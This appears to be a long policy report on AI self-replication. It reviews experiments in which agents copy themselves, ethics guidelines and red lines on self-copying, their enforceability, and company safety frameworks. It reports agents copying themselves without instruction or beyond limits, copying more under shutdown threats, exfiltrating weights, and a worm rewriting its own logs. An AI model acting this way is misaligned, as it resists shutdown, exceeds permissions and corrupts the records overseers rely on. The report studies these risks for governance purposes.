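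Zhang and colleagues also repeated the heavy-load scenario with four of the configurations, telling the agents not to consume any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying altogether, and o4-mini went from copying in nine trials to copying in two. The ban had almost no effect on the other two models. Qwen3-32B, without step-by-step reasoning, still copied in nine of ten trials. Claude Sonnet 4 copied in all ten according to the study's results table, although the text describes the Claude models as complying perfectly.

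In another variation, the researchers kept the ban and warned the agents that they would be shut down and replaced if they failed. With this warning, o4-mini made copies in three trials, up from two, and made too many copies in two trials, up from none. Zhang and colleagues call this a concerning tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake. With ten trials, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

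In these scenarios, the agents directly controlled the cluster, with no approval step and few limits on their permissions. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is realistic for individual developers and small teams, who often work this way, but less so for large companies, which usually do not. Some agents were also confused about what they were copying. Qwen3-8B, for example, picked the first service in an alphabetical list and added instances of that service instead of its own.

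Other studies have found uninstructed attempts under more contrived conditions. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and others that trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then exfiltrated its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Pan and colleagues report some cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task copied itself after finding that people planned to shut it down. In another of their scenarios, they told the agent to avoid shutdown, so its copying is weaker evidence of a spontaneous tendency to self-copy.

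AISI, by contrast, had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations by the end of 2025. These findings are compatible, because uninstructed copying appears when a scenario gives the agent a reason for it, such as a service to save or a threat to avoid, and AISI's result suggests that it is otherwise rare. How often ordinary work gives agents such a reason is unknown.

### How far the results carry over

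Critics mainly object that the targets were too easy. Jamieson O'Reilly, the security specialist who doubted that large transfers would go unnoticed, also points out in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that the researchers planted the weaknesses for the models to find. Air and colleagues concede much of this. Each of their websites had one simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where real websites rarely keep them. They expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable chips, which they did not test.

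Guan and colleagues used more realistic weaknesses, taken from public catalogues of flaws that attackers exploit in practice. They also included three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm read public information about these flaws while it was running and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. But every machine on the network had at least one weakness, which is unrealistic because a real network would have a few vulnerable machines among many secure ones.

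The size of the weights is a second obstacle. The largest Qwen model in Palisade's tests takes up about 119 gigabytes. To get around this, an agent can download public weights to the target, or a worm can let several copies share one model, but both approaches have drawbacks. Tom's Hardware notes that moving models between household devices, or splitting one across them, would create a lot of network traffic and be easy to detect. Smaller models are easier to move but fail more often, as Anthropic's tests showed.

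It is harder to judge whether anyone would notice in time, because neither the Palisade websites nor the simulated company network had active defences. Air and colleagues respond that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. This comparison somewhat overstates the agent's chance of going unnoticed, since the Mandiant figure covers intrusions of all kinds, and few of them involve copying 100 gigabytes to a machine that then runs its chips at full load. On the other hand, Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have helped their worm hide. The experiments don't show whether active defences would reduce the agents' success more than better disguise would increase it.

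Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found Anthropic's research technically interesting but suggested that the company had exaggerated the risk, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate*. He said that running a model on cheap televisions is not in itself a major threat. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University considers the scenario possible and worth studying, but of unknown probability. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver is more worried, because a worm that finds its own way into devices and doesn't depend on a central service would be much harder to stop.

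Anthropic has an interest in warning about open-weight models because it sells closed ones. But the charge of exaggeration applies more to the forecast than to the measurements. The company's own figures for speed and computing power make the TV-box worm look weak. Two other groups, using different models and networks, also found that agents can spread between vulnerable machines, so the basic result does not depend on trusting Anthropic.

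The same caution applies to forecasts from Palisade, which built a public simulator of how such agents might spread. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that the simulator shows what would happen if agents were as effective in the real world as in the tests, but whether they would be is disputed.

Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were less concerned about AI getting out of control than about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques. The experiments support this ranking, because a criminal can supply the motive that today's agents mostly lack, choose an open-weight model, and rent the first machine for a dollar or two an hour.

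### Which elements researchers have demonstrated

Agents can make a working copy of themselves that includes the weights, the harness and the prompt, and the copy can make further copies, as the chain across four countries showed. Agents can also obtain computing power by taking over machines, although they have done this only on machines that researchers had prepared. None of the end-to-end tests required agents to earn money to rent computing power.

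Persistence remains largely untested. The experiments give rough values for λ_spawn, the rate at which new copies start, but none for λ_takedown, because nobody was trying to remove the copies. None of these tests has shown a leading closed model taking its own weights from its developer's servers and running them elsewhere.

AI agents have copied themselves without being asked in controlled tests, most clearly on clusters where they already had permission to add instances. The agents that broke into other machines and installed full copies of themselves had all been instructed to do so. In no experiment described here did an agent decide unprompted to break into an outside machine, install a complete copy of itself there and keep it running while defenders tried to remove it.

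## What ethical guidelines for AI contain

The best-known ethical guidelines for AI appeared between 2019 and 2023, before the Fudan team reported that language models could copy themselves. They focus on discrimination, privacy and physical safety more than on self-copying. Between them, they also cover human oversight, stopping a system that misbehaves, and who is accountable for it, all of which matter once a system starts copies of itself. A few other texts mention self-replication directly.

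### What most guidelines have in common

*Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 guidelines from companies, governments, professional bodies and others, and grouped their contents under 11 principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the ways drafters interpret it |
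|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explaining decisions, publishing source code, disclosing a system's limits |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Removing bias, letting people appeal decisions, sharing the benefits of AI |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Safety in general, or avoiding discrimination, loss of privacy or injury |
| Responsibility | 60 | Acting with integrity, settling liability in advance, reporting wrongdoing |
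| Privacy | 47 | A value to uphold, or a right that the law should protect |

The other six principles are beneficence, freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity. "Autonomy" here means the autonomy of people, not machines. None of the 11 principles is about systems that copy themselves, although one of the 84 documents, the Asilomar AI Principles, has a clause on them.

The counts overstate agreement, because drafters disagree about what a principle means, why it matters, whom it applies to and how to put it into practice. Principles can also conflict. For instance, collecting more data about more people may make a system less biased, but it gives those people less control over their data.

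Responsibility is the most important of the five principles for systems that can copy themselves, but drafters rarely define it. Jobin and colleagues found that different guidelines assign it to developers, designers, "institutions" or "industry". Some drafters insist that only humans can ultimately be responsible, while at least one would hold AI accountable in a human-like way. These differences may not matter much when one company builds, runs and profits from a system, but they matter more when a copy is running on a stranger's server and nobody ordered the copying.

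### Four influential documents

In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. It has five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. It also advises governments on matters such as research funding and retraining workers. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD expects governments that adhere to it to do their best to carry it out. A revision in May 2024 added a provision on overriding and decommissioning AI systems.

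An expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) a month before the OECD published its own guidelines. The group's guidelines list seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness and accountability. In 2020 the group added a checklist that developers can use to assess their own systems.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) covers the widest range of subjects, from data governance to gender, education and the environment. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, emphasises human oversight in its summary. Many governments made clear during the negotiations that the document was entirely voluntary, according to Global Partners Digital's *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021).

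NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF 1.0) reads more like a management manual. It sets out results that an organisation should achieve under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Several are directly useful against unwanted copies, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems, monitoring how they behave in operation and having a procedure for retiring them safely.

### Oversight of copies

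The OECD asks those who build and run AI systems to provide "capacity for human agency and oversight". The European Commission's expert group names three approaches to oversight: a human in the loop; a human on the loop, who watches the system and can step in; and a human in command, who decides whether and when to use the system.

All three assume that someone makes a decision at some point. NIST describes one such point, an initial "go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy a system. An agent that copies itself during a surge in traffic does not return to that point. A human in the loop could still stop the copy if the harness held the command for approval. A human on the loop could stop it only if the new instance appeared on the screen they were watching, which is likely only on the company's own machines. A human in command made the relevant decision weeks earlier,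 about the first instance.

The European guidelines leave the choice of approach open, so a company could follow them in good faith and choose an approach that would miss a system's copy of itself.

### Shutting copies down

The 2024 revision calls for AI systems that can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely" if they risk causing undue harm. NIST similarly wants organisations to be ready to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that perform badly, as quoted in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*.

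Both provisions assume that the operator knows how many instances exist, because it can deactivate only the instances it can find. What they require also depends on what counts as one system. The OECD defines an AI system by whether it infers from its input how to generate outputs, and gives no rule for counting copies. If each copy is a separate system, an operator can decommission the original while its copies keep running. If the original and its copies are one system, the operator must remove all of them. The second reading fits the purpose of the provisions much better, but an operator could never be sure that it had complied.

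NIST's inventory would help with this if the software added each new instance automatically. Staff could then compare the list with what was running and investigate any difference. An inventory that employees fill in by hand would list only the instances they knew about, and no inventory would include a copy outside the organisation's network.

### Accountability for copies

The OECD holds "AI actors" accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems. It defines them as those who play an active role in a system's life cycle, including "organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI". This assumes a known operator. When an agent has copied itself onto another firm's server, it is hard to say who that is:

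- The company that installed the original deployed an AI system, but not this instance of it.
- The firm that owns the server supplies the machine and the electricity without knowing it.
- The model's developer certainly played a part in the life cycle, but may have published the weights years earlier.

The company is the most natural choice to hold responsible, since it gave the agent its task and tools. The wording complicates this slightly, because the duty to manage risks depends on an actor's "ability to act". The company may have no way to reach the copy, while the server's owner can wipe the machine but has done nothing that would make it responsible.

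The principle also calls for traceability, meaning records of the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system, so that people can investigate what happened. Such records would be valuable after an unapproved copy, when the main question is how it happened. But the agent would have made most of the relevant decisions, and the records would come from its own harness. Guan and colleagues had to stop trusting their worm's logs because the worm had rewritten parts of its code.

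These provisions work reasonably well while the copies stay on the operator's machines. In Zhang and colleagues' cluster tests, for example, the owner of the cluster could have counted the instances, deleted the extra ones and identified who had started the agent. The provisions weaken as copies move onto machines the operator does not control.

General wording lets these guidelines cover new risks without amendment. The OECD, for example, asks for oversight "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art". Now that researchers have shown agents making more copies than a task needs, it is fair to argue that appropriate oversight includes a limit on the number of copies. But an operator cannot tell in advance whether a particular limit is strict enough. Critics often make the broader complaint that principles of this kind have no force.

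### Guidelines that name self-replication

The earliest of the three best-known texts is the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from a conference in California. The institute is a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity.

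The principle permits self-replication but leaves the measures undefined. It also covers self-replication only in systems "designed to" do it. The models that copied themselves in the Fudan and Palisade tests were general-purpose models, and their developers could reasonably say that they had not designed them to replicate. Under Principle 16, which is broader, humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". But a manager who tells an agent to keep a service running has arguably delegated the decision to add instances, so this principle doesn't settle whether the agent may copy itself.

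In March 2024 scientists went further at a meeting in Beijing, the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's top prize, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five red lines, which are limits that nobody may cross, whatever the benefits. The first rules out any system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance".

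The word "able" makes this a rule about capability, so it would apply to a system that could copy itself but never had. The statement uses the same word for cyberattacks and deception. Its rule on power seeking is instead about conduct, since it says that no system should "take actions" to increase its influence unduly. The statement does not explain the difference.

The rest of the sentence is harder to interpret. "Explicit" presumably excludes approval inferred from a broad goal, so an agent told only to keep a service running would not have approval to copy itself. It is unclear whether a manager can approve ten copies in advance or has to approve each one. The statement also leaves open who may give approval, so a criminal who orders an agent to spread has given explicit human approval.

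The words "and assistance" add a second condition. Read literally, the rule forbids a system that can copy itself without help, even when someone has told it to. The chain of copies that Air and colleagues started with a single prompt would therefore breach the rule, although every copy counts as instructed replication. The drafters may have meant only that a person should stay involved.

The IDAIS red line covers both exact copies and "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so it would apply to a model that trained an equally capable successor. It probably would not apply to what GLM-5.2 did in Anthropic's tests, where it installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on simulated Android devices, because Llama already existed and is less capable.

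The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer, as did Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.2. The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with strong means of enforcing it.

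The *Global Call* distinguishes red lines on how AI is used from red lines on how it behaves. It gives examples of both without endorsing any, and leaves the exact definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its example on self-replication would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Like the Beijing wording, this restricts capability, but unlike that wording, it does not also require human assistance.

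A World Economic Forum article (2025) describes "behavioural red lines", which restrict conduct instead. One of its examples is a system "engaging in unauthorized self-replication". A system crosses this line only if it copies itself. "Unauthorized", like "authorization" in the Global Call, is also a better word than "approval" because it implies that whoever approves the copying must have the right to do so, which a criminal would not have.

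| Text | What it restricts | How strict it is | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principle 22 (2017) | Systems designed to self-replicate in a way that could lead to rapid growth | Permits them under strict control | None stated |
| Beijing statement (2024) | The ability to copy or improve itself | Prohibits it | Explicit approval and assistance |
| World Economic Forum (2025) | The act of self-replicating | Prohibits it | Authorisation |
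| Global Call (2025), in one of its examples | Developing or deploying systems capable of replicating themselves | Would prohibit it, if governments agreed | Explicit authorisation |

According to the *Global Call*, all 193 UNESCO member states adopted a flat prohibition on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. That prohibition covers what people do with AI, so a government can comply by telling its officials not to use AI in these ways. Agreement on how AI systems themselves should behave seems further off. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists loss of control among seven areas where workshop participants wanted red lines, but the specific lines in it did not have everyone's support.

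### Prohibiting an ability or an action

The main argument for prohibiting the ability to self-replicate is that a rule about conduct applies only once a copy exists, and by then it may be too late to find every copy. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a lead organiser of the Global Call, shares this concern. Fast Company's *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (2025) reports his fear that a few organisations could cross dangerous thresholds before legal limits exist, and that later remedies may be too little or too late. He and others want proof in advance that a system will not cross those thresholds.

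A rule about what a system is able to do also applies to someone who can obey it, because the developer is usually known and can test a model before releasing it. IDAIS therefore makes developers responsible for showing convincingly, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will stay within the red lines. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later IDAIS meeting, says that developers must demonstrate this to the authorities in their own country.

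The main objection to banning the ability to self-replicate is that it is not a separate skill that a developer could leave out. The Fudan test required ordinary system administration, which companies buy AI agents to do. The test results support the objection. Success rose with model size in the Fudan study, and the Claude models in Palisade's tests improved mainly at getting software to run on an unfamiliar machine. A model that can install almost any program can probably install itself, so a literal ban on the ability could outlaw most good programming agents.

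It is also not obvious when a system becomes "able". Claude Opus 4 installed a working copy of Qwen in two of 36 trials. If that rate counts as "able", a developer would have to show that its model never succeeds, which is much harder than showing that it sometimes does. The Fudan results suggest that a better harness might also produce a success after the developer's tests have ended.

A defender of the Beijing wording can reply that it refers to an AI *system* rather than a model, and that a system includes the harness, its permissions and the security around the weights. A closed model that cannot read its own weights cannot copy them, however good it is at programming. This reading also makes sense of the phrase "without explicit human approval", since approval can give the system access to a new machine even though it does not change the model's skill.

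The reply is convincing for closed models but not for open-weight ones, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them in a different harness without restrictions. The Beijing statement doesn't say whether releasing a capable open-weight model crosses the line. If it does, the line would prohibit models that many people use for ordinary work. If the line doesn't apply to such models, it would exempt those that can copy themselves most easily.

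Prohibiting self-copying, rather than the ability to do it, avoids most of these problems. Nobody has to decide what level of capability to prohibit, and programming agents stay legal. Investigators can also prove that a copy exists more easily than testers can prove that a system is unable to make one. But a system cannot be punished, so the rule would have to name a person or company responsible for the copy, and it would still take effect only after the copying.

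A third option is to prohibit people from running an agent that can start copies of itself unless software limits how many copies there can be and where they can run. This rule would apply before any copying took place, and to a person who could obey it. It would have prohibited the arrangement in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where the agents controlled a cluster with no approval step. Tests of ability would still be useful because they would show which agents needed the limit.

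This seems the best choice for companies that want to comply. It would do little about someone who downloads a model to misuse it, since that person would ignore the limit. Only a ban on releasing capable models could stop that person from getting the weights, which is the strongest remaining argument for a rule about ability. That argument applies only to future models. Anyone can already download Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across four countries.

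## What makes a guideline enforceable

A limit on how many copies an agent may make, and where they may run, gives a company a rule it can obey. Making the company obey it is a separate problem. Whether a rule is enforceable depends on six conditions:

1. A named party who must comply. A dog cannot obey a rule against biting, so the law puts the duty on its owner.
2. A standard definite enough that someone can break it. Drivers can argue about whether they drove "carefully", but not about whether 70 kilometres an hour exceeds a limit of 50.
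3. A breach that someone can observe. A ban on smoking in aircraft toilets works because each toilet has a smoke detector.
4. An authority that can reach the party. A city can put a parking ticket on a foreign car but may have no way to collect the money.
5. A consequence that outweighs the gain. If a car park costs $40 and illegal parkers get a ticket one time in four, the fine must exceed $160 before illegal parking costs more on average.
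6. Time to act before the harm spreads. A fine for lighting a campfire in a dry forest may deter the next camper, but only a ranger who arrives while the fire is small can save the trees.

Some of these conditions can compensate for others. A larger fine can make up for a lower chance of getting a ticket, for example, but no fine works if nobody knows whom to charge. Slow enforcement is harder to compensate for, because an authority can punish every offender and still act too late to prevent the harm. Delay is tolerable for most offences because whatever broke the rule does not copy itself during an appeal.

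### Why critics doubt that principles are enough

Many AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, such as avoiding harm and respecting people's autonomy. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that the resemblance is misleading because AI development lacks the institutions that support medicine's principles.

Doctors broadly share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. Companies and their employees owe their fiduciary duty mainly to shareholders, so they have more to gain by ignoring a principle that conflicts with profit.

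Medicine also has a long professional history, in which scandals have led to more specific rules. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed Nazi experiments on people. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable account of what a good developer does. Hospitals can consult ethics committees and precedents when they apply a principle, but AI developers lack proven methods for doing so and have to work out for themselves what "fairness" requires. Ethical standards for AI are therefore rarely definite enough for anyone to say when a developer has broken them.

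A doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose the licence to practise. The main professional bodies in computing, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE, can do little more than expel a member, who can keep working because few countries require a licence to write software.

Mittelstadt concedes that medical ethics has not prevented all negligence, and since 2019 a few legislatures have put legal duties on AI developers. The argument still holds for principles with no law or licence behind them. It also fits evidence Mittelstadt cites from other fields. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, found that merely having a code of ethics has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only when organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

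*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compares 21 guidelines. Seventeen discuss accountability, but only two include any technical explanation, so a developer could learn that accountability matters without learning what to build. The usual penalties for ignoring a guideline are a damaged reputation and exclusion from a professional body, and Hagendorff considers both weak.

Hagendorff also makes the more serious charge that guidelines from the AI industry serve to persuade legislators that binding law is unnecessary. If so, an unenforceable guideline could be worse than none, because it would delay binding law. The charge is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can observe the laws that legislators would otherwise have passed.

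Reputation sometimes matters more than this suggests. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US military project, after its employees protested, as Hagendorff acknowledges. But employees can only protest what they know about, and they are unlikely to know about a copy of a system on a stranger's server.

### An experiment with a professional code

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading a code of ethics affects what developers decide. In the study, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience imagined joining a company as lead developer.

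The researchers told 34 of the students and 56 of the professionals only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other 29 students and 49 professionals that the backbone was the ACM's code of ethics, and gave them a short version with access to the full text. For each of 11 scenarios, all participants then chose one of two actions or answered that they were unsure.

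The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In one scenario, a developer could take company data home on a personal hard drive or stay at work longer. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code would have taken the data home, as would six of the 56 who had not.

Hagendorff cites this study in describing the effectiveness of codes as "almost zero", which goes further than the data, because groups of this size can reveal only large effects. In the scenario about a responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose one particular option, compared with 59% of those who didn't, and the students differed by a similar amount in the same direction. This may well be chance, since it is one scenario of 11, but the study was too small to rule out a real effect of that size.

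The design has other limits. Participants said what they would do, which may differ from what they would do at work. The control group had just read that the company valued ethics, so the comparison measures only what a code adds to a general reminder. Earlier research outside software development is more favourable to codes. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

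One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an official inspection. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them would have written such software. The other students were significantly more willing to write it. Students who follow this kind of news may be more scrupulous, but they may also have remembered that getting caught cost Volkswagen about $30 billion. The imaginary company in the experiment had no inspections or penalties to enforce its code of ethics. The experiment is therefore good evidence that just giving developers a code changes little, but it is weak evidence about the effect of enforced codes.

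### How soft rules harden

A guideline that carries no penalty can gain one, most simply when a funder or customer makes compliance a condition of payment. A cloud company could also refuse to host agents unless the customer agrees to limit their self-copying, and close the account of anyone who breaks the agreement.

Courts can also help enforce a guideline. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published guideline can serve as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. Such evidence could be especially useful because, as Mittelstadt notes, software engineering has no well-defined professional standard of care. For the same reason, a defendant could argue that few developers follow the guideline. A company's own safety statements can also be evidence that it deceived the public.

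Legislators and regulators can also borrow a guideline's content. A biosafety consultant quoted in APHL's *National Institute of Health Launches Biosafety Modernization Initiative* says that the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with dangerous pathogens in the United States, uses National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines as one source of regulatory guidance.

Signed certifications can make breaking such conditions much more serious. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes a US policy on high-risk biological research that requires institutions to certify their compliance. Those that don't comply risk loss of funding, up to five years of ineligibility, and liability under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

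Hardening a guideline in these ways mainly gives someone the authority to enforce it and adds a consequence for breaching it. It does not necessarily make breaches easier to detect, although a funder can also require recipients to report problems.

### Two earlier sets of rules for things that replicate

The US National Institutes of Health introduced its guidelines on recombinant DNA almost 50 years ago. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA into a molecule that can replicate in a living cell. The current guidelines also cover the molecules that result from this replication, so nobody can escape the rules by arguing that later copies are new material.

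The NIH Guidelines are binding because they are a condition of funding. *NIH Guidelines Overview*, a set of training slides from Nova Southeastern University, states that "guidelines" does not mean "optional". An institution that takes NIH money for research they cover must apply the guidelines to all such research it conducts, whoever pays for it. A local biosafety committee must approve the riskier experiments before they begin. The committee must have at least five members, including two from outside the institution, and nobody may review a project in which they have a financial interest.

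The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, tried to do something similar for machines that did not yet exist. Critics feared that molecular nanotechnology, which means building things with molecular precision, would lead to tiny machines that copied themselves out of control. After a workshop in California in 1999, the institute drafted guidelines that cited NIH's as a successful precedent. A version from 2000 states that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in an uncontrolled environment, and that replicating systems should produce audit trails.

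| Condition | NIH guidelines | Foresight guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Named party | The institution that receives the money | Developers, industry and governments in general |
| Definite standard | Four containment levels and lists of experiments that need approval | Some definite design rules, with compliance scored from 0 to 5 |
| Observable breach | Reports to NIH and published committee minutes | Audit trails and inspections, if developers agree to them |
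| Authority | NIH, over institutions that it funds | None |
| Consequence | Loss of research funding, or a need for NIH's approval of every project | Commercial disadvantage, "if possible" |
| Time | Approval before the experiment and physical containment during it | Limits on replication, if designers build them in |

Some of the Foresight Institute's design rules are more definite than most AI principles, but nobody had the job of checking compliance. The 2004 version of the guidelines asked professionals, companies and governments to score themselves. Martine Rothblatt, who commented on a later draft, interprets the guidelines as allowing controlled replication by an "ethical party". That would probably mean someone with a perfect score, so developers would in effect be certifying themselves.

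Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, admits that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation made acceptance difficult, and leaves legal enforcement to future versions. This shows that writing good technical rules is easier than finding someone to enforce them, but not that the guidelines failed to prevent anything, since the machines they were meant to control did not exist.

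The NIH guidelines have a large gap because NIH can only encourage companies and laboratories outside its funding rules to comply. Jacobstein reports that privately funded researchers kept submitting their projects for review anyway and that the guidelines achieved their intended effect, but gives no figures for either claim.

NIH is still trying to improve both observation and compliance. Since June 2025 it has required institutions to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy that would replace the guidelines, cover other biological hazards and require institutions to publish their incident reports. NIH also asks how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions it does not fund.

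### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Engineered bacteria multiply without anyone approving each division. NIH instead applies its approval rules when a scientist introduces the DNA into a cell, and its containment rules to the place where the cells then multiply. Limits on where and how often an AI agent may copy itself would work similarly.

Those limits would be harder to maintain than a laboratory's. A laboratory has an address, trained staff and specialised equipment, whereas anyone can start an agent on a rented machine. Unlike bacteria, an agent that meets a barrier can look for a way around it, for example by searching for passwords. NIH also has influence because it pays for the research. Private investors fund much of the leading AI work, so a government would need other leverage, such as its own purchases of AI or conditions on the companies that rent out computing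 power.

The Foresight guidelines suggest making replicators depend on broadcast instructions or on artificial "vitamins" that do not exist in nature. This is their most useful idea, but in AI it applies mainly to agents that rely on a closed model, because an agent with its own weights has no such dependence.

Jacobstein also warns that a 99.99% effective ban could leave a dangerous technology in the hands of the 0.01% who ignore it. This objection is more serious for AI than it was for nanotechnology. Building a molecular replicator would have taken a sophisticated group considerable effort, while anyone can download an open-weight model that can copy itself.

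### What self-copying makes hardest

An agent's ability to copy itself mainly makes the conditions on the named party, observation and time harder to meet. A rule can still set a definite limit, such as ten copies on the company's own servers. If a known company started the first agent, an authority can usually reach that company, and a fine or a lost contract will hurt it as much as it would any other business.

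A rule can make the company that started the first agent responsible for all its copies, but an investigator still has to trace a particular copy to that company. The weights may not help, because a copy of a public model such as Qwen3.6-27B can be identical to the file everyone else downloaded. The harness, prompt and login records are more likely to identify the source, but an agent could alter or delete them. Foresight proposed building traceability into every replicating device. A harness could similarly give each copy an identifying mark, although a criminal could remove it.

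A copy is difficult to observe once it has left the company's own servers. NIH can require a university to report an accident because the accident happens in the university's own laboratory. A company required to report an escaped copy may know nothing about it, and the firm that could find the copy may have no duty to look.

Slow detection also leaves less time to act. Until someone notices the copies, λ_takedown is zero and their number grows at the full rate λ_spawn. If three new copies started each week and detection took ten days, the median Mandiant reports for intrusions in general, about four copies would exist before anyone removed the first. Defenders would then have to remove more than three a week to reduce the total.

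There would be about 13 copies if nobody acted until the end of a 30-day reporting period like the one in the NIH guidelines. Institutions must already report some exposures to dangerous organisms immediately (NIH, 2026). A rule on AI could require the same for unapproved copies, but people can only report copies they have noticed.

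## Replication thresholds in company safety frameworks

A company safety framework can apply before any copy of a model has escaped, because it depends on the developer's tests of its own model. Self-replication was one of the first abilities to appear in these frameworks, but by December 2025 only one of the 12 companies that had published a framework, the small coding start-up Magic, still gave it a full threshold of its own.

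### From a test result to a decision

Most frameworks consist of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place. Developers use evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, to determine whether it has reached a threshold. The safeguards usually include better security for the model's weights and limits on what customers can do with the model.

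Tests can miss an ability, so a framework also needs a rule for doubtful cases. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company would act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of capability in each risk area. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release. One that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

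While Astra was still in development, internal evaluations showed large advances in its programming and cybersecurity skills. After considering these results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability, though it had not established that Astra had reached that level. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

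On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said that this finding and its agents' break-in at Hugging Face had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring, alignment (making a model's goals match its developer's) and containment at every stage of training. Containment keeps a model inside its test environment, which also stops it from installing itself elsewhere. A cybersecurity threshold can therefore lead to a safeguard against self-copying, even if nobody has tested the model for it.

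### Anthropic's threshold

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that showed early signs of autonomous self-replication. A model met this threshold if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. The tasks were simpler steps towards replication, such as obtaining resources and navigating computer systems. Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks, which it expected to change.

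In October 2024, version 2.0 turned the trigger into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer automatically require them. Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger while still working out what the threats were, and that it now believed replication at that level did not justify ASL-3.

Version 2.2 kept the checkpoint and described the danger behind it, which was that systems could earn money and use it to run copies of themselves in "large-scale, hard-to-shut-down operations". The test itself measured general software engineering, again with tasks of two to eight hours. If a model passed, Anthropic would aim to be at or near ASL-3 security, publish an update and start testing for more serious abilities.

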